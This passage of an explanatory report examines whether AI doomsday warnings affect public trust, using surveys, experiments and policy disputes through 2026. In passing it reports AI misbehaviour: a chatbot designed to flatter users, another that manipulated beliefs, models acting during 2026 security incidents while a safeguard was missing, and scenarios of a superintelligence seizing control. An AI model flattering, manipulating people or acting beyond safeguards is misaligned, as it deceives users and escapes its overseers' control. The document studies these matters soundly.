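People who saw more risk trusted AI systems, companies and government less. Perceived risk was also the strongest predictor of support for both policies. Demographics and exposure to AI explained only 6–8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

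General trust in government is negatively correlated with support for slowing AI (−0.28). People who trust government also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and so see less need for restrictions. Among people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and AI systems, those who trust government more are somewhat more willing to let it intervene. Bullock and colleagues' conclusion that people who trust government more are more supportive of regulation holds only in this comparison.

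### Why the survey cannot show that warnings caused distrust

Bullock and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether fear of AI or distrust of the companies came first. They acknowledge that they could not test cause and effect. Fear of AI may reduce trust in the companies, but people who already distrust the companies may be quicker to believe that their products are dangerous. A suspicious temperament may also produce both attitudes.

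Some of the correlation between perceived risk and distrust of companies may also come from overlap between the questions. A person who doubts that creators can control every future version of an AI scores lower on trust in companies, but that doubt is also most of what people mean by the risk of losing control.

The survey is even weaker evidence about doomsday projections in particular. Only one of the four risk statements concerns extinction, and Bullock and colleagues do not report how that statement alone relates to trust. They asked how often people encountered AI systems and news or stories about AI, but not whether they had heard a warning of extinction. People with more exposure saw slightly less risk (−0.11) and trusted AI systems considerably more (+0.49). We can learn little about warnings from this, because the measure combines using AI with reading about it.

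The data are public, so other researchers could examine the extinction statement separately. The Statement on AI Risk appeared on 30 May 2023, while the survey was under way. If the data include interview dates, researchers could compare answers from before and after that date as a rough test of whether the Statement changed trust.

*Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found a similar link between fear and distrust in a November 2024 survey of 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the United Kingdom. People who agreed more strongly that "AI scares me" trusted it less. Complete agreement, compared with complete disagreement, was associated with about one point less trust on a seven-point scale in the UK and about 0.6 points less in Japan. In both countries, people who trusted government, university scientists and other people in general trusted AI more. If trust in institutions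 carries over to AI, a warning that damages that trust could also lower trust in AI. But this too was a single survey, and Pickering and colleagues say they cannot make causal claims.

### The closest experiments

Researchers have run experiments with doomsday messages, but to measure outcomes other than trust. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* measured support for AI, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how likely and how important people thought a catastrophe was. Hoes and Gilardi gave separate groups headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. This design would suit a study of trust, but they wanted to know whether one worry displaces another.

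In the 2024 experiment with mock news articles, people who read the negative article came to agree slightly more that science replaces old problems with new ones, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The positive article had no such effect. A warning about AI may therefore also reduce goodwill toward scientists, although the negative article was not about extinction.

Even without a warning, people seem to distrust an advance more when it involves AI. In the trial that Brookings describes, a representative panel of Americans read about either AI developments or other scientific ones. According to the trial's registration, *In AI We Trust?*, they then rated how much they trusted the development and how afraid and excited it made them. Fear explained most of the extra mistrust when the subject was language, but excitement mattered more in medicine. This suggests that fear can lower trust,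 but more for some uses of AI than for others.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) shows that people's reactions to AI also depend on how it is described. Participants trusted government more when they read that AI was handling routine government work and bringing clear benefits than when they read about officials working without AI (3.71 against 3.21). Three other descriptions of AI in government lowered trust.

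Experiments have measured how warnings about chatbots affect trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Some saw a label disclosing the flattery, and others saw one that also described its effects. Both labels lowered trust in the chatbot's morals and competence, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, so the groups still overlapped almost completely. The labels had little effect on how far people accepted the chatbot's advice. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect.

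More specific warnings can have larger effects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People who used it were much less likely to think the chatbot had good intentions (3.51 against 5.02), and the chatbot changed their beliefs less. After dealing with this one chatbot, people also trusted AI in general less, whether or not they had used the interface. The researchers told everyone about the manipulation before the final questions, so the fall in trust may come as much from learning about it as from experiencing it.

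There is less evidence that a threat can increase reliance on AI. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a review of studies of public opinion, notes that trust in AI seemed to rise when people were thinking about death, as during the COVID-19 pandemic. Perhaps some people in a crisis value efficiency more than human contact. But the threat was a virus that AI could help fight, so the finding may not apply when AI is the threat.

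### Trust in 2026

In the United States, trust in AI has fallen while use has risen. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 36% of Americans did not trust AI at all in May 2026, up from 27% in August 2025. Another 27% trusted it only a little. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%.

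These trends can coexist because people can use something without trusting it. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn to use AI, even against her ethics, to stay competitive in the job market. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports research from August 2026 in which 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Support was higher, at 78%, among the people who used AI most. They may have seen more of AI's faults, or they may be more impressed by what it can do.

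Americans trust AI companies little more than they trust AI itself. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 79% of Americans aged 18 to 29 did not trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly.

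People who want more control over AI often have little confidence in the politicians who would have to impose it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) describes another Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that slightly more people trust Democrats than Republicans on the issue, and that many are unsure or trust neither party. This is awkward for people who warn about AI and then call for government action.

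Trust differs a good deal between countries. In Pickering and colleagues' surveys, average trust in AI was 3.41 out of 7 in Japan and 2.48 in the UK. Trust in government was low in both (3.36 and 2.85), and trust in university scientists was higher (4.19 and 4.76). Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* cites a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans, and calls fear of AI largely American. The low trust in AI in the UK suggests otherwise, though trust is not the same as optimism about AI's benefits. In YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons had a negative opinion of AI companies, but tobacco and gambling companies were far less popular.

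It is not clear from the timing that doomsday warnings caused these changes. The fall in trust that Morning Consult measured came before Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, when the first warnings from chief executives made headlines. By 2025 it had fallen to 31%, so any damage from those warnings did not last. It rose to 39% in 2026.

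There is also little sign that trust collapsed after Coxon's post. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September. Navigator Research found that favourable opinion of AI rose from 42% in September to 46% in the first days of October, while unfavourable opinion fell from 51% to 45%. Changes this small may be partly chance, and neither question is about trust. But if the most widely seen doomsday warning so far had badly damaged confidence in AI, these polls should show some sign of it.

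### Jobs, electricity and the conduct of companies

People have many reasons to distrust AI besides the fear that it will kill them, including the fear that it will take their jobs. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults expect AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Research suggests that the true share is smaller, but people can lose trust in AI over a job loss that they wrongly blame on it.

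Still, people who fear losing their jobs to AI may not distrust it. Pickering and colleagues expected workers who thought AI would replace them to trust it less. They found no clear relationship in the UK, and in Japan those workers trusted AI slightly more. Pickering and colleagues suggest that Japan's ageing population and labour shortages may make automation seem necessary. The result may not hold for the United States in 2026, where the job market and the mood are different.

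Anger over data centres and their electricity use is another likely cause. Common Dreams (2026) cites an Annenberg poll in which more than 60% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. In 2025, opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion, according to figures Axios took from CNBC.

The companies' own record is another possible source of distrust. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) lists a $17 billion settlement by Meta alongside job fears and data centres as reasons for the backlash. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, also blames a decade of concern about privacy and the decline of once-useful online services. Morning Consult found that trust in the whole technology industry fell during 2024 and 2025, particularly in developed countries. Some distrust of AI may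 therefore be distrust of the technology industry in general. ZURB quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" decades in the making. That explanation is convenient for the head of a young company, but the figures for the wider industry give it some support.

These explanations could all be true at once, and doomsday warnings could also affect trust. A person who is paying more for electricity may be more willing to believe that the company responsible is also risking human survival. Surveying the same people about their bills, jobs and fears before and after a major warning would help show how much each cause contributes.

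### Warnings from the people who build AI

A warning from the head of an AI company is harder to interpret than one from a retired scientist, because the company head stands to profit from what people believe. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), a journalist at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, argues for a cynical reading. Kayser-Bril starts with American cigarette companies, whose executives met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Nuclear companies similarly played down the risk of accidents, whereas AI executives say that their products might end civilisation.

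Kayser-Bril thinks executives issue these warnings because they benefit their companies. A company that describes its technology as supremely dangerous can present itself as the only one able to control it, and can persuade politicians to rely on voluntary rules. The best evidence is that some of the executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, but none of them stopped developing AI. In September that year Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning of extinction and seconds later praised voluntary rules in the United States. She afterwards pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

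The sequence is suggestive but has other explanations. A company that really fears AI may keep building it because it expects a less careful rival to get there first, which is how Amodei justifies Anthropic's work. That reasoning may be both self-serving and sincere. Kayser-Bril offers no direct evidence of a plan, and thinks executives more likely noticed the story's power than agreed on the story in secret.

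Few leaders of large technology companies warn of extinction, which suggests that such warnings are not good for technology companies in general. The journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed these leaders' public statements for The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024, when nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms. He found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of a large technology company who had explicitly said that AI poses an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly asked Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

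This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which in 2023 had much less revenue than Microsoft or Amazon and more need to convince investors that they were building something extraordinary. Lovely points out that their leaders also became more cheerful as their companies grew. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Lovely takes this as a sign that the fear was real and that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators then muted it. A commenter on the article thought Altman had cynically talked up the danger while it brought in support and dropped it when it became inconvenient. Altman's change of tone is consistent with both readings.

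Warnings also hurt the companies that issue them. Axios argues that they appeal to investors, by suggesting that only a few companies can build the technology safely, but put off consumers. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. In March, an NBC News poll found that only 26% of voters had a positive view of AI, and several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". But the recent remarks he had in mind were largely about jobs and social disruption, so they are a poor guide to how much talk of extinction hurts the companies.

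In April, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its new cybersecurity model, Mythos, because it considered the model too powerful for wider release. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping* points out that OpenAI restricted access to its own security tool soon afterwards. Both companies may have been marketing, but both may also have had a real reason for caution, since a restriction can serve as publicity and protect people at the same time.

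If warning the public reliably raised or lowered trust in an executive, people should rate executives who warn differently from those who don't. In August 2026, Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, in a poll for CNBC, whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI.

| Executive | Public position on the danger | Share who do not trust them |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Not worried about AGI | About 65% |
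| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Warned of extinction, later more optimistic | 69% |
| Elon Musk | Has warned of extinction for over a decade | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Dismissive | 71% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Warns of catastrophe and of job losses | Over 75% |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | Warns of extreme social disruption | 81% |

Amodei's candour, if it is candour, has not made young people trust him, but reassurances have not made them trust Zuckerberg either. Musk and Karp are controversial for reasons that have little to do with extinction. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 31% trust Altman and 69% distrust him. Since these add up to 100%, respondents apparently could not say that they had never heard of someone, so some of the distrust of less famous executives may be unfamiliarity. The poll came before Coxon's resignation, and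 nobody seems to have asked the same question about Coxon, Hubinger or Bengio.

The simplest way for a listener to deal with a speaker's conflict of interest is to look for people who do not have one. Bengio runs no AI company and gives much the same warning as the executives who do. Someone who ignores every chief executive therefore still has to consider the argument, though Bengio's agreement does not prove the warning correct.

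### When decisions outrun human checking

The discussion so far has treated lower trust as a drawback. In the 2023 editorial by White and colleagues, the physicist Dietrich Brandt, who spent three decades working on complex systems of people and machines, asks instead how people can decide, as they come to trust AI more, whether it "deserves and continues to deserve our trust". He writes that they would increasingly have to make that judgement within microseconds because the machines act so fast.

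His main example is finance. Banks have used trading algorithms for decades, and he thinks these have already contributed to market crises. A faster system can detect tiny fluctuations that would once have gone unnoticed in ordinary business, and act on them before anyone has decided whether they matter. When many such systems react to each other, a small disturbance can cause a sudden, unexpected change. The people in charge may also depend more and more on technology they do not understand in depth, and an ethical code is little help to them if the system leaves no time to apply it.

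Nobody can review a decision in a microsecond, so the checking has to happen before or after it. Stock exchanges, for example, set rules in advance that halt trading when prices fall too far. Airline passengers rely on the people who certified the aircraft and investigate accidents, rather than inspecting each adjustment the autopilot makes. When a system acts this fast, trusting it depends on trusting whoever tests it, limits it and can stop it.

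The security incidents of 2026 suggest that speed is only part of the problem. Anthropic's models worked long enough that a person could have noticed, but the people responsible were trusting a safeguard that was not in place.

Whether lower trust is harmful depends on what people stop trusting. After those incidents, it is sensible to be more sceptical of a company's assurance that it has isolated a dangerous model. But someone who stops using a reliable translation program because of a warning about superintelligence loses a useful tool for no good reason, since the warning had nothing to do with translation. The 36% who told Morning Consult that they do not trust AI at all probably include both kinds of people. Pickering and colleagues similarly write that misplaced trust can amplify harm where oversight is weak.

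A useful warning would make people better at deciding when to rely on AI, whether or not it lowered their overall trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health information, treats these as separate outcomes. Its hypotheses are that people who learn about specific risks will trust AI less than people who see a generic disclaimer, but will feel more confident in deciding whether to rely on it. That confidence can be mistaken, so the best measure would be how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. A typical doomsday projection is not much help with this because it concerns future systems and gives no guidance on which of today's answers to believe.

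It may be more useful for judging institutions. Brandt proposes an international AI safety foundation, modelled on the public bodies that made flying safer despite pressure for short-term profit. It would train and continuously supervise the people who build and run AI systems. Something like this would probably be popular. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority of Americans want AI companies to be required to meet independent safety benchmarks. Passing them would be a better reason to trust a company than its chief executive's apparent sincerity, as long as the tests showed how a system behaves in real use. Anthropic's own tests failed to show this before the security incidents.

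The comparison with aviation has one serious weakness. As Brandt says, the world created its air-safety institutions "after some serious disasters". Investigators could study the wreckage, find the fault and correct it in the next aircraft. Learning from accidents may also work for trading algorithms and chatbots. But if the people who warn of extinction are right, nobody would survive the worst AI accident to investigate it, so an AI safety institution would have to earn trust before it had a disaster to learn from.

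## The dispute over ethics, safety and attention to present harms

Some critics object to doomsday projections mainly because they think the projections divert time and money from problems such as biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, divides people in "AI ethics", who work mostly on present harms, from people in "AI safety", who work mostly on preventing catastrophe.

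### What a warning might displace

The hypothesis combines four claims:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- News coverage: journalists write about extinction instead of present harms.
- Research money: funders pay for work on catastrophe instead of work on present harms.
- Lawmaking: politicians regulate imagined future systems and leave current ones alone.

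Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A person can become more worried about everything at once, but foundations have limited grant money and legislatures have limited time. Even so, extra attention to extinction could displace something unrelated to AI. Survey experiments can test the claim about public concern, but testing the other three requires records of articles, grants and laws.

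### The case from Bender, Hanna and *Nature*

The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, argued in Scientific American in 2023 that attention should go to the harms AI was already causing. Their article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They also say that talk of extinction might weaken regulation, because company laboratories publish papers that outsiders cannot check, people who fear AI cite those papers, and politicians then concentrate on imaginary dangers. In the summer of 2023, for example, AI companies met President Biden and made voluntary commitments about "the most significant sources of AI risks", which Bender and Hanna call toothless.

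A *Nature* editorial that year, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", also criticized the doomsday story. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial argued that the story encourages countries to race each other to build AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

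Bender and Hanna called the danger a fantasy partly because they denied that language models could reason, comparing them to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", after the fortune-telling toy. That denial is hard to maintain after the mathematical proofs of 2026. Bender was still accusing the companies of "unsubstantiated claims of power" in May 2026, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), though there is now evidence for much of that power. But the harms Bender and Hanna list, such as wrongful arrests caused by software, do not depend on whether AI can reason.

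### Price's reply

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they examine many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one can do so much harm.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned in 1986 that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit, at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Applied to eight billion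 people, that probability gives an expected loss of 800 lives. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction is 38,000 times that limit.

The comparison is loose because an airline's risk applies to each flight, and Price does not say what counts as a flight for AI. It could be each new model, each year or the whole future of the technology.

One objection is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people have given for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This reply relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy. But dismissing the danger requires confidence that it is extremely small, and unreliable estimates cannot justify that confidence either.

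Price's rule is a good reason to investigate the risk of catastrophe. It doesn't determine how to divide a budget, since harms that are already happening also have a strong claim on resources, and it doesn't show that present harms get enough attention when people warn of catastrophe. Price wants a single research community to handle both kinds of risk. He adds that today's decisions about technology can limit the choices people have later, so neglecting either kind would be a handicap.

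### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about public concern in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the online panel Prolific. Each person took part in only one experiment. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

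Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. Depending on their group, all five were about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in its tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

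- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remain statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

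| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently make present harms seem less serious, and in Study 1 they made AI seem more capable of causing those too. Participants in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them than to cause a catastrophe.

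One result in Study 2 does fit the distraction hypothesis. People who had read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After adjustment for this, the result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold (P = 0.051). It also did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants. The experiments therefore give no consistent sign of distraction, but they can't rule out a small amount of it.

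The impact ratings are also odd because participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, although human extinction would presumably be worse than biased software. Perhaps they found extinction hard to take literally, or gave a high rating to anything that sounded bad. Either way, the impact scale may be a poor measure of people's priorities.

Reading a few headlines once is also weaker exposure than following months of news. Hoes and Gilardi did their fieldwork in 2024, before the incidents and resignations of 2026 made the danger more concrete. Their headlines about existential risk added to what participants read, whereas a newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about wrongful arrests. People who never see the dropped story could end up less concerned about wrongful arrests even if the extinction story had no effect on them.

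Still, this study is the best evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that frightening people about the future makes them indifferent to the present. When it appeared in 2025, Narayanan, a prominent critic of extinction forecasts, wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that campaigners for AI ethics and AI safety had often helped each other influence policy, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

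### Coverage and research money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results on public concern can't show what happens inside newsrooms, foundations and legislatures. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

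Critics often assert that talk of extinction dominates the news. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists criticise technology leaders and celebrities for "monopolizing global discourse", and reporters for inviting them to do so. The newspaper study in The Conversation found that AI had overtaken nuclear war in articles using the word "apocalypse". This confirms that alarming coverage grew, but not that coverage of present harms shrank. Swoboda and colleagues point to Google searches, where interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as extinction became a bigger subject. But search data don't measure news coverage.

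Researchers could run a better test by sorting several newspapers' articles on AI by subject and counting those on present harms before and after each major warning. They would need the number of these articles as well as their share of AI coverage. If coverage doubles and most of the new articles are about extinction, the share on present harms will fall even if the number of articles about them does not.

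Funding is easier to trace, though the figures are incomplete. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on how to define the field, argues that projects on present harms could lose funding if funders take "AI safety" to mean only the prevention of catastrophe. Those projects would automatically become a lower priority, and their researchers would have to justify them as indirect ways of preventing catastrophe. Experts on present harms would also lose their place in political discussions of safety. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how many funders use this narrow definition.

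Some early grants suggest the opposite. In August 2023, soon after the extinction warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That is about $440,000 a year, roughly double what Ford gave it in 2019 or 2020. Ford's support for DAIR, where Hanna works, rose from about $330,000 a year under a 2021 grant to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million on present harms.

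These grants make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely, but they don't rule out a slower loss, since foundations can take many months to decide on a grant. They also don't show what the same organisations would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

### What happened to the laws

Swoboda and colleagues break the critics' case into four alleged effects of talk about existential risk: it increases investment and hype, lets executives dominate debates, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the group has some stake in the dispute.

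Their reply on investment is fairly convincing. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Their reply on how companies frame the debate is less convincing. They cite Google's apology for biased images from its Gemini model as a sign that companies take present harms seriously, but a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer that lawmakers focus on other risks.

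Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs, though extinction had been in the news for months. Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month did emphasise existential risk. They think this is natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit focuses on global warming and leaves air pollution to national governments. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, but biased software and misinformation also cross borders.

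California's Senate Bill 1047 is a clearer test, because fear of catastrophe plainly shaped it. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, which would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies legally liable. The bill refers to AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Critics complained that such proposals steer American policy towards speculative threats.

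Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said it could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, and that by focusing on the largest models it overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as harmful. He also signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. The bill about catastrophe failed while bills about present harms became law, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction hypothesis were true. A critic could still reply that SB 1047 took up months of lawmakers' time and that they might have passed more bills on present harms without it.

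Bareis and colleagues' other examples vary in strength. They mention that the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. That is real influence, although we can't tell from the appointment what he added or removed. They also argue that Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, and the ties of Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance, brought existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. This example is much weaker, because Andreessen wants to speed up AI development and access to politicians can serve many purposes besides preventing extinction.

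People who want to slow AI down made two further proposals in 2026. In July, employees of AI companies asked for government help to pace development in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In November, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for the leading laboratories that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

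Some of these measures could also help with present harms. Outside testers can check a model for discrimination as easily as for deception, if the law requires it. But the waiting period would not help someone denied a loan by a biased system.

| Case | What is documented | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's speech, 2023 | She repeated the warning of extinction to the European Parliament | The warning led her to favour weaker rules |
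| British summit, 2023 | Existential risk was a main subject | Governments did less about present harms |
| SB 1047, 2024 | A group that warns of extinction helped draft the bill | California passed fewer laws on present harms |
| Pacing proposals, 2026 | Staff and a chief executive asked for government action | Lawmakers will neglect other harms |

Warnings of catastrophe have clearly reached lawmakers and shaped what some of them propose. But in each of these cases, the claim that the warnings left people less protected from present harms is still an inference.

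### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The distraction hypothesis assumes that present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. People on both sides have encouraged this assumption. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that the harms Gebru studies could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

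Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways a catastrophe could happen. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative one builds up from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

The argument draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small failure spreads through the connections, and other parts amplify it. Once the system is fragile enough, a minor shock can change it abruptly. For example, a mistake by one trading program may set off automatic responses from others. Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to links between the economy, politics and the military. If automation makes people poorer, they may be more receptive to propaganda. A government that responds with more surveillance may provoke resistance,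 which may lead to even more surveillance.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. In it, fake content has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The scenario involves no superintelligence, so objections about machine goals or consciousness do not apply to it.

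Kasirzadeh's scenario is not a forecast, and some of its parts, such as an engineered pandemic, are disasters in their own right. It therefore doesn't show that ordinary present harms would be enough. Societies also recover from damage, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but does not try to locate the point of no return. Without some way to recognise that point, people could call almost any harm a step towards extinction, which would make the term useless.

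The idea nevertheless weakens the case for treating ethics and safety as rivals. If lost trust, insecure devices and concentrated power make societies less able to survive a shock, then work on present harms also reduces existential risk. Even someone who expects a decisive catastrophe has reason to support that work, because a government that cannot get reliable information to its citizens will struggle to respond to a dangerous AI system.

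People would still have to make choices. Swoboda and colleagues note that someone worried about current AI may want companies to clean biased and offensive material out of their training data, while someone worried about superintelligence may think that would achieve little. They also consider the claim that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as greed, carelessness and poor regulation, so that correcting those failings would make special work on extinction unnecessary. They reply that this is either false, since separate pieces of careful research might combine into something dangerous, or true only because it counts every possible mistake as a human failing. And people would have to study the catastrophes anyway to find out which failings matter most.

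### A safety foundation modelled on aviation

In the editorial by White and colleagues, Dietrich Brandt proposes an international safety foundation, which could work on both kinds of harm. He has little faith in the alternatives. Some schools have introduced ethics lessons, with very little success in his view, and companies recite the ethics in their mission statements like a "magic mantra" while they maximise profit. He blames short-term greed, which he thinks teaching ethics has not cured.

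Brandt offers two models from aviation for an AI safety body, the Flight Safety Foundation and the safety branch of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The foundation is a non-profit that does research and gives advice, while the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. This difference matters more than he suggests. An AI body that could only advise would depend on the goodwill of the companies he distrusts. A body that could stop products would need governments to agree on a treaty or pass matching laws.

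Aviation is also a useful model because investigators study near misses as well as crashes. A fault that causes a near miss may later cause a crash. An AI body that collected reports of minor failures would be similarly well placed to notice the build-up that Kasirzadeh describes, and it would not have to decide in advance whether ethics or safety matters more.

A foundation would still have to decide what counts as a failure. Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, but people disagree about what an AI system should say. In the same editorial, Jan Söffner describes how the artist Mo Salemy put the same questions about gender to GPT in English and in Farsi. The English answer treated being transgender as something to respect, and the Farsi answer treated it as an abomination. Brandt acknowledges the difficulty and asks who will be able to cope with so many different values. The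 foundation might do best to begin with failures that nearly everyone recognises, such as unauthorised access to computers or false medical advice.

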